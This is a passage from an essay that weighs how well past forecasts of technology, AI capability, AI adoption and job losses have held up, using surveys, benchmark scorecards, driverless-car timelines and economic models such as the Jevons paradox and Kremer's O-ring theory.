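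Forecasts about computing have done better than most. About 80 percent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication were correct. Kott and Perconti's military forecasts scored 0.87 for information technologies and 0.65 for physical ones such as guns and vehicles. Albright's explanation is that computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters could extend a trend.

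*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Expertise in the particular technology made no difference to accuracy. These results give little reason to think that Hinton's and Amodei's expertise in AI helps them predict what employers will do.

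### Why the hit rates are hard to trust

Muehlhauser reviewed studies of this kind in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far to rely on long-range forecasts. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much from the studies.

Vague wording makes old technology forecasts hard to grade. In 1964 forecasters predicted a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that this came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Whoever grades the forecast has to choose a meaning, already knowing what happened. Few of the old forecasters also gave probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. Kott and Perconti made the problem worse by turning statements that a technology might be possible into statements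 that it would exist.

The studies also do not establish how hard the forecasts were. Anyone can get a high score by predicting things that nobody doubts, such as a larger world population. An average of 0.76 would be impressive if ordinary readers in the 1990s would have scored 0.4, but not if they would have scored 0.75. Comparisons within a study, such as short against long horizons, are somewhat more reliable than the hit rates because the same scoring rule applies to both groups, though one group may still contain easier forecasts.

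### Frey and Osborne's 47 percent

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. This was the most quoted estimate of how much work could be automated before the recent AI boom. With the help of machine learning researchers, Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on those labels and on nine features of each job, such as how much originality, persuasion or manual dexterity it needs. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of computerisation, and the 47 percent is the share of workers in occupations with a probability above 70 percent.

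Frey and Osborne wrote that these occupations could be automated over "perhaps a decade or two", and that they were not estimating how many jobs would actually be automated. People often retell their forecast as a prediction that 47 percent of jobs would disappear. The United States had about 20 million more jobs in 2025 than in 2013.

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn (2016) questioned the estimate itself in a paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They argued that people with the same job title do different tasks, many of them hard to automate. Using workers' own descriptions of their tasks, they put the share of jobs at high risk lower, at 9 percent.

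In a later OECD paper, Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez (2021) examined employment changes in 21 countries between 2012 and 2019. Using a newer measure of risk, they found that employment had grown by 6 percent in high-risk occupations and 18 percent in low-risk ones. Such measures may therefore help predict which occupations will grow slowly, even when few of those occupations shrink.

Frey and Osborne's ranking looks less accurate for software. Their model gave application software developers a 4 percent chance of being automatable, but AI now writes most of the code at some leading companies. Writing code is only part of the job, so this doesn't prove the estimate wrong. Still, few people in 2013 expected AI to be able to write programs before it could drive lorries.

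### Driverless cars

Executives have promised driverless cars with dates attached, which makes them easy to check.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people will experience driverless cars within five years | Waymo, Google's sister company, opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2016: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not do it by then |
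| General Motors, 2017: a driverless taxi service in large cities in 2019 | Its Cruise subsidiary began public rides in San Francisco in 2022, and GM stopped funding the taxis in 2024 |
| Musk, 2019: over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began with a few cars in Austin in June 2025, each with an employee on board |

First use came about three years later than Brin predicted, a modest error for a five-year forecast. Musk's forecast of a million cars was about wide use, and it missed by far more. By spring 2025 Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week, so the technology works and is spreading. But at the end of 2026 people still drive nearly all American taxis, lorries and delivery vans.

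A car that can handle 99 percent of situations still needs a driver, because the remaining 1 percent can kill someone. Companies also have to test driverless cars and get permission in each place they operate, and one accident can undo years of work. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked down. Mistakes in most office work are less dangerous, because a person can correct a bad draft before anyone acts on it.

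### Cash machines and bank tellers

People often cite cash machines as proof that automation doesn't destroy jobs. The economist James Bessen, who made the example famous, found that the average American urban bank branch employed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, which encouraged banks to open more, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. For every 2,000 tellers in urban branches in 1988, there were therefore about 1,860 in 2004, a fall of only 7 percent. Cash machines were not the only reason for the growth in branches, because states had also relaxed their limits on them.

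The number of US tellers fell from about 560,000 in 2010 to about 350,000 in 2022, as customers began banking on their phones and banks closed branches. A forecast that automation would cut the number of tellers would have looked wrong for four decades after the first American cash machine in 1969. It would then have looked right, but largely because of phone banking. Radiologists have also gained from rising demand so far, but the tellers' experience is a reason not to assume that this will continue.

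### Solar power beat the official forecasts

Technologies can also spread faster than experts expect. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar power, the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The Economist noted in 2024 that the world had passed that level in 2016, fourteen years early. By the end of 2024, capacity was more than 1,800 gigawatts.

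The IEA says that such projections describe what would happen under existing policies and are not forecasts. That is a fair defence of a single report, but the agency kept underestimating solar power for years. Factories made panels more cheaply as they made more of them, and each fall in price brought new buyers. The IEA gave this cycle too little weight in its projections.

Solar power was also one of the slowest technologies in Fink and colleagues' data, with an average lag of 56 years from the first silicon cell. A technology can remain expensive and little used for half a century, then exceed official forecasts within a decade. Forecasters who expected solar to grow slowly because it had started slowly were wrong once growth sped up.

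### How far AI has spread

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. The share that said they had used it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent by late 2025, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18 percent, so almost half of the new figure came from the change in wording. Under the new wording, the share rose from 17.3 percent that month to 24.6 percent in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

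These figures count every business equally, regardless of size. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, the share was 40.7 percent in October, according to a calculation in Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that weighting firms by their number of employees raised the national figure for the winter of 2025–26 from 18 to 32 percent.

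Other sources give higher numbers. More than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). But its data come from the payments company Ramp, whose customers may buy new software sooner than most firms. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026) and found that 69 percent of their firms used AI. The executives themselves used it an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

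The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey a representative sample of Americans every quarter about their use of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or code. The first row below comes from their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, and the others from the St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which uses the same survey.

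| Employed Americans aged 18 to 64 | Summer 2024 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI for their job | 33.3 percent | 45.2 percent |
| Used it for work in the past week | 28.2 percent | 39.2 percent |
| Share of working hours in which it helped | 4.1 percent | 6.3 percent |
| Share of working hours it saved | 1.6 percent | 2.2 percent |

If all the assisted hours came from people who had used AI in the past week, they used it for about 16 percent of their working time, or a little over six hours in a 40-hour week. Averaged over all workers, including those who didn't use AI, the time saved was about 53 minutes a week. Workers estimated these savings themselves, and METR's trials showed that people can judge such savings badly.

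AI use has also spread to most occupations, but it is common for few tasks. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). For less than 3 percent of job tasks, at least half of the people who do the task use AI.

Wide use of AI could come long after first use. If both measures kept following an S-curve towards 100 percent at their 2024–2026 speed, half of workers would use AI by early 2027, but AI would not help with half of working hours until about the end of 2036. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows where either curve will level off, and better AI could steepen both. The hours measure also counts only time that people spend working, so it leaves out work that AI does entirely on its own.

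Few firms report effects on jobs so far. Tabarrok reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 95.7 percent of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had made no difference to their employment over the previous six months, while 2.3 percent said AI had increased it and 2.0 percent said AI had reduced it. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to cut employment at their firms by an average of 0.7 percent over the next three years.

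Firms have become better at predicting their own use of AI. In 2023 they expected the share using it to grow by more than a quarter in six months, and it grew by 14 percent, according to TechInformed's account of a government working paper. In late 2025 a little over 20 percent of firms expected to be using AI six months later, and just over 21 percent were. This is encouraging for short forecasts, but the firms were predicting whether they would use AI at all, which many had probably already decided.

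### Will AI spread like earlier technologies?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's large economic effects will take decades. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products and adopting them. Methods can improve in months, but developers have to learn what works in each industry, people have to acquire new habits, and organisations have to change their procedures and rules. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, adoption also has to wait for evidence of safety. Faster research doesn't remove these delays, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the reorganisation of work to take as long as it did with electricity.

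The main reply is that AI needs little new equipment where people use it. A factory owner who wanted the full benefit of electricity had to buy motors and often put up a new building. An office can start using AI on the computers it already has, and the supplier can improve the model for every customer overnight. AI needs enormous data centres, but a few companies build them for everyone. AI can also help firms reorganise, for instance by writing the software that connects it to their old systems.

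Early adoption of generative AI was fast. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) found that about 40 percent of working-age American adults were using it two years after ChatGPT appeared, compared with 20 percent for the internet at the same stage. At work, it spread only about as fast as the personal computer had. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such comparisons count people who barely use the technology, and data on hours of use support their objection.

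Programming is the strongest evidence that AI can spread quickly. In little more than a year, AI went from writing hardly any of Anthropic's merged code to writing most of it, and the engineers' work changed too. But Anthropic builds the tool, employs experts in it and can test most code automatically, advantages that an accounting firm or a hospital doesn't have.

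## Have AI forecasts erred only by expecting too much?

No, forecasters have often expected too little since 2021, although the most famous failed forecasts promised human-level AI decades too early. In 2022, skilled forecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025.

Forecasters have overestimated some of AI's abilities and badly underestimated how much customers would spend on it. Both errors contradict the common view that people underestimate what AI can do and overestimate its economic effect, although that view fits much of the evidence about mathematics and jobs.

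### The early promises

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted in *Heuristic Problem Solving* that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion". They also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new theorem within the same period. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, 29 years after the deadline. The theorem took about as long. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, which people had posed and then failed to prove for some sixty years.

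Simon went further in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), writing that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". In 1970 Life magazine reported that Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky later said the reporter had misquoted him, but he had written in a 1967 textbook that within a generation people would substantially solve the problem of creating AI.

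In a seldom-quoted part of his book, Simon predicted that full employment would continue because people would move to the work in which they had the greatest advantage relative to machines. He was far too optimistic about what machines would be able to do, but much closer to right about employment. That doesn't confirm his reasoning, since the machines he had in mind did not exist by 1985.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for patterns in such forecasts in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They started with 257 predictions about AI, the oldest from the 1950s, and found 95 that gave a timescale for human-level AI. They reduced each to a single date and compared it with the date of writing and the predictor's expertise. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates, and the predictions that had already failed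 looked much like those that could still come true.

This suggests that expertise in AI did little to improve the predicted dates. But the sample includes only predictions that people chose to publish, and someone who expects human-level AI in 20 years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in 200.

### Mathematics tests that AI passed early

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest in which forecasters predicted AI's scores on four benchmarks, or standard tests. One of them, MATH, uses problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved about 7 percent of the problems, and the forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022. Google's Minerva model reached 50.3 percent by then, close to the 52 percent they had predicted for 2025.

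AI also beat the forecast on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, scoring 67.5 percent against a predicted 57.1. It fell short of the forecast on the robustness benchmark, which measures how well a model recognises images altered to fool it.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran a larger test in 2022. Its tournament brought together 169 people, some of them experts and others "superforecasters", who had excellent records on earlier forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to four results that AI went on to achieve:

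| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |

If we treat each result as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Both are far worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50 percent every time.

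The experts were more accurate on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that the institute could score, which also covered subjects such as weapons and climate technology. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about slow changes, which suit such a rule.

The same people expected too much of green technology, so they weren't cautious about all technology. They thought that machines would be capturing 0.3 to 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Carbon capture depended on companies building expensive plants, whereas an AI laboratory can pass a mathematics test with one good model.

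The Olympiad result was still partly a surprise in July 2025, the month of the competition. The prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* put the chance at 45 percent that month, though an AI system had reached silver standard a year earlier.

### What AI researchers expect

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, while others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation.

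| Survey | Even odds for all tasks | Even odds for all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | late 2130s |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for all tasks moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in little more than a year. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. The dates have not always moved earlier, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a consistent shift in that direction. An earlier survey it cites placed the even-odds date around the middle of the century, and the 2016 respondents then put it at 2061. The date for all occupations also moved later between 2016 and 2022.

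The gap between the two columns is hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close. Yet the 2023 answers are 69 years apart. Slow adoption can't explain the gap if respondents followed the instructions, which were to consider only what would be feasible in both questions.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they point to differences in the questions. Before estimating a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last for machines to take over. Thinking about a surgeon's working day may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may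 also have thought about employers and regulators despite the instructions.

Answers to the question about tasks also depended on its wording, so the exact year they implied means little. Half the respondents gave the probability that machines would reach this level within set periods, such as 10, 20 or 50 years, and their answers implied even odds after 34 years. The other half gave the number of years until the chance reached 10, 50 and 90 percent, and their answers implied even odds after 17 years.

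The respondents' shorter-term forecasts are easier to check. The 2016 group underestimated how much AI would improve by 2022 at writing text and code, and overestimated its progress at playing games and in robotics.

### The mathematics of 2026

The 2023 survey also covered famous open problems in mathematics. Researchers thought it would be 27 years, or 2050, before AI had an even chance of solving one, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. That is three years after they expected machines to be better than people at everything. The later date suggests that respondents thought this kind of work exceptionally hard for AI, though it doesn't strictly contradict the earlier one, since mathematicians rarely solve such problems either.

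It took three years. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check each step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

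Both are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a group of experts called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Only a year before, in August and September 2025, 277 of them gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving one of the problems, or substantially helping to, by 2027, and a 20 percent chance by 2030, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

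Those figures are close to what the base rate alone would give. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another solution is about 9 percent by the end of 2027 and 19 percent by the end of 2030. Many of the panel's more cautious members cited this record. It was a sensible starting point, but it measured how fast people solve such problems without AI.

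The panel's error may be smaller than it looks. Some members gave low answers because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after a solution appears, so they may have thought an AI solution was more likely than an official award. Others were wrong about capability itself, claiming for instance that the current type of AI could not do creative mathematics at all.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus were also cautious. Around November 2025, 61 of them expected someone to solve the next Millennium Prize Problem in September 2031, according to figures listed beside isinlor's question *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI* (2020). The middle range of their forecasts began in October 2028, two years after OpenAI's solution.

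The boldest forecast was the most accurate. In January 2025 Google DeepMind's chief executive said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and would need another year to year and a half. That period ended in July 2026, and OpenAI's solution came two months later. His date was nearly right, although he had expected his own company to solve the problem.

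Even people who follow AI closely underestimated its progress in 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, listed five things that AI probably couldn't do by the end of the year and expected to be right about four. One was writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a leading journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. The year's AI proofs far exceed that standard, so that prediction was wrong unless "from scratch" rules out any human help.

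AI also improved quickly at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. The index measures capability, regardless of whether clients hire AI agents.

### Forecasts for a single year

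Long forecasts take years to score, so some groups now ask for predictions about the next twelve months. From November 2024 to January 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their median forecasts with what happened by the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
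|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a human expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40 percent | 40.7 percent |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 88 percent | 80.9 percent |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60 percent | 72.6 percent |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62 percent | 82 percent |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
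| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2 percent | 0.6 percent |

The forecasters did well on capability overall, but they were not typical, because half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. A group with unusually high expectations was therefore about right for one year, but we can't infer from this how the average expert would have done.

Their largest error was underestimating annual revenue, calculated as December's revenue multiplied by twelve. The survey gave an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple within a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion, far below the actual result.

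Cotra made the same mistake. She came third in the survey, but she overestimated nearly every benchmark and predicted revenue of about $17 billion. She noted that her errors were the reverse of the usual pattern.

In spring 2026, AI again advanced faster than the LEAP experts expected. They predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

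In the same survey, the experts' median date for AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at most non-physical work was 2050, assuming such AI arrives before 2100. They gave that an 80 percent chance, so the probability by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. It reaches 50 percent sometime between 2050 and 2065. The experts' date is 24 years after 2026, and the AI researchers' date of 2047 is 24 years after 2023. Both intervals fall in the range that Armstrong and Sotala found so common, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the dates, though it doesn't make them wrong.

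### Why people remember the optimists

Forecasts that expect too much are usually proven wrong sooner than those that expect too little. Suppose half of a group predicts that a machine will be able to do a task in 10 years, the other half predicts 50, and it happens in year 25. From year 10 until year 25, only the optimists' forecasts can be graded, and they are all wrong. In year 25, the cautious forecasts prove wrong too, by 25 years compared with the optimists' 15.

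Human-level AI is still in that middle period. Simon's date has passed, so we know his forecast was wrong, but nobody can yet say whether a forecast of 2116 was too cautious. The failures in a list of old predictions about human-level AI will therefore all be forecasts that expected it too soon.

Cautious forecasts are also less memorable, and many sceptics never name a date. The astrophysicist Piet Hut did, telling the New York Times in 1997 that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

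Recent scorecards have the opposite bias. They include many benchmarks because benchmarks produce clear numbers, and AI companies work hard to raise those numbers. A higher score can exaggerate what a model can do in practice. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, METR found that software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI solutions that passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. A forecaster who underestimated benchmark scores might therefore still have been right about how much useful work AI could do.

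### Capability, spending and jobs

It is better to separate how much people use and pay for AI from what happens to employment. The usual summary groups these together under "economic effect".

| Subject | Expected too little | About right | Expected too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | MATH; Olympiad gold; Millennium Prize Problems; Cybench | FrontierMath; RE-Bench | Simon on all human work; SWE-bench Verified; robustness |
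| Use and spending | Revenue of AI companies; Krishna's 20 to 30 percent of code | Share of working hours, so far | Amodei's 90 percent of code by September 2025 |
| Employment | No clear case | Simon on full employment | Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists |

AI has exceeded cautious forecasts most often in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and a model can train on many problems. But the row has entries in all three columns, so "people underestimate AI" is a poor rule for predicting any single ability.

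Forecasts about use and spending have also erred in both directions. Amodei's forecast about AI-written code proved too high, while one that IBM's Arvind Krishna made the same month proved too low. The State of AI Report predicted that investment in humanoid robots would fall in 2025, but it more than doubled to $3 billion.

One forecast of AI adoption is on course. Experts expected AI to help with 18 percent of American working hours in 2030, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The share was 6.3 percent in spring 2026. If it keeps growing at its recent rate of about 28 percent a year, it will reach roughly 17 percent by mid-2030.

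In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He was explaining why he expected driverless taxis to spread slowly, city by city, before eventually operating nearly everywhere. The comparison fits work that needs permission or new equipment. It fits AI companies' revenue less well, because customers can start paying for a model the day it comes out.

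The evidence about employment is the weakest. Hinton's forecast is famous partly because it failed, and Sam Altman was relying on his own memory when he admitted that he had expected more job losses by now. Neither example comes from a sample chosen before anyone knew the result. Employers can also pay for AI without cutting jobs, so high AI revenue doesn't show that forecasts of job losses were right.

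Better evidence will come from forecasts already on record. LEAP's experts expect junior hiring at large technology companies to stay near its current low, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The 2022 tournament also asked what share of people in rich countries would be working or looking for work in 2030. The institute can score those answers the year Amodei's forecast reaches its deadline.

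## Why do short, specific forecasts about jobs tend to miss?

Forecasts that a job will disappear by a particular date often fail because job losses usually come at the end of a series of changes, each of which takes time, and because making work cheaper can raise demand for the people who do it. The best-known forecasts are also unusually bold, and often come from experts in the technology who know less about the job. These explanations fit the forecast about radiologists better than the one about code, and most of them would weaken if AI could do every task.

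### Several things have to happen in turn

A forecast that AI will halve employment in an occupation within five years depends on capability, adoption, task takeover and job cuts, in that order. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) separates the steps in much the same way. If the four steps have chances of 90, 70, 50 and 50 percent (invented figures), each assuming that the earlier steps have happened, the chance of all four is:

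0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.16

The forecast therefore has a 16 percent chance, although no single step is less likely than not.

A short window lowers each of these numbers, because every step uses up time that the later ones need. Suppose instead that all four steps are certain to happen eventually, that each takes two years on average after the previous one is complete, and that an unfinished step is equally likely to finish at any moment.

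| Window | Chance that the first step has happened | Chance that all four have happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 63 percent | 2 percent |
| 5 years | 92 percent | 24 percent |
| 10 years | 99 percent | 73 percent |
| 20 years | over 99 percent | 99 percent |

A forecaster who considers only the first step would be very confident in a five-year forecast that has a one in four chance of coming true. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades scoring experts' predictions, describes a similar pattern, in which people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term.

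For radiologists, the sequence stopped mainly at the third step, because rules on signatures and payment kept a doctor responsible for nearly every scan. The code forecast needed fewer steps. AI had to be able to write the code, and programmers had to let it. This may be why Anthropic reached 90 percent only about nine to twelve months late.

The jobs forecast can come true without all four steps, because some employers have stopped hiring in the belief that AI will soon be able to do the work. Multiplying the chances of the four steps leaves out this possibility, so it underestimates the probability that the forecast comes true.

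Breaking a question into parts can also produce probabilities that are too high. Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, then had them judge detailed scenarios involving elections, a referendum and the economy. Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that their probabilities added up to 1 for the simple question but to 1.58 on average for the scenarios, even though the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't total more than 1. A forecaster who multiplies or adds the probabilities of several steps should compare the result with a direct estimate and with the base rate.

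### Cheaper work can mean more work

In 1865 the British economist William Stanley Jevons noted that as steam engines used coal more efficiently, Britain burned more of it. This is now called the Jevons paradox, and Amodei invoked it in May 2026. Torsten Slok of the investment company Apollo applies it to jobs. Lichtenberg explains that if AI makes lawyers more productive and legal services cheaper, people may buy so much more legal help that the country needs more lawyers.

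Whether this happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. The calculation follows a model by the economist James Bessen:

1. Workers become g times as productive, so each unit of output needs 1/g as much labour.
2. Competition pushes the price down to 1/g of what it was.
3. Customers respond by buying g^e times as much.
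4. Employment is the quantity sold multiplied by the labour per unit, so it changes by a factor of g^e × 1/g = g^(e − 1).

If productivity doubles and e is 0.5, employment falls to 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71 of its old level. If e is 1.5, it rises to 2^0.5, or about 1.41. When e is above 1, employment grows faster as automation speeds up.

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, roughly estimated the elasticity for three American industries and found that it had fallen from well above 1 to nearly 0.

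| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but Americans used a hundred times as much cotton cloth, partly because of population growth and higher incomes, so the industry needed more workers. Bessen explains the later decline in jobs by noting that people value some uses of a product more than others. Someone who owns one set of clothes will buy more when cloth gets cheaper, and then perhaps curtains. Once people have all the cloth they want, they buy little more when the price falls. The broadwoven textile industry went from over 300,000 production workers in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, though imports caused some of that loss.

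The formula fails if a company keeps the savings instead of lowering its price, or if the elasticity changes as the price falls. It also assumes that wages stay constant and that labour is the only cost. The last assumption matters a lot for entry-level jobs. Suppose junior analysts account for a fifth of the cost of a consulting project. If AI doubles their productivity, the project becomes only 10 percent cheaper. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, clients buy about 17 percent more projects, but each project needs half as many junior hours, so employment of junior analysts falls by about 41 percent. Lichtenberg makes a similar point about law, where growing demand could benefit partners while first-year associates lose document review work.

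The formula also stops working if machines replace people completely, because selling more of the product then creates no work for people. Complete replacement has been rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Some others disappeared because people stopped wanting the service. The comparison doesn't show how many occupations shrank by half but survived, so it can't serve as a base rate for Amodei's forecast.

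Radiology resembles the cotton industry in its early years, because Americans had far more scans after digital images made them faster to read. But insured patients rarely pay the full price of a scan, so shorter waits probably raised demand much as a price cut would.

For software, *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) suggests that cheap code could meet needs that were once too small or temporary to justify the cost, but says nobody yet knows whether demand will grow faster than costs fall. Chen and Stratton's study of coding agents doesn't answer this question. The steady employment they found would fit an elasticity of about 1. But finished work did not clearly increase either, so g may have stayed close to 1, in which case employment would hardly change whatever the elasticity.

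### The tasks left over can become more valuable

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components and exploded in 1986 because one kind, rubber seals called O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) used this example to describe work in which a mistake in any task can ruin the whole product. He wanted to explain wage differences between rich and poor countries, but economists now apply his model to automation.

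In the model, each task has a quality q between 0 and 1, the share of the product's maximum value that survives that task. The expected value of a product that needs n tasks is:

maximum value × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Suppose a product needs five tasks and a person does each at a quality of 0.8. Improving the last task to 0.9 adds 0.8⁴ × 0.1, or about 4 percent of the maximum value. If a machine does the other four tasks at 0.99, the same improvement adds 0.99⁴ × 0.1, or nearly 10 percent. Automating four tasks more than doubles the value of improving the fifth.

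Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add the worker's time to this model. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better, so partial automation can raise workers' income. The usual measures of AI exposure average the risk over separate tasks. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that these measures will overstate how many workers AI displaces when tasks depend on one another in this way. Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022), in *The Remainder Effect*, likewise argue that automation raises the rewards for skill at the remaining tasks.

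Gans and Goldfarb also find that adoption can come in jumps even if the machines improve smoothly. Suppose a worker does two tasks at a quality of 0.9 each, which multiply to a total of 0.81, and could do one of them at 0.98 with twice the time. Handing the other task to a machine raises the total once the machine's quality passes 0.81/0.98, or about 0.83. While the machine improves from 0.6 to 0.82, the employer has no reason to automate. At 0.83 the employer automates the whole task, although the machine is still worse at it than the worker was.

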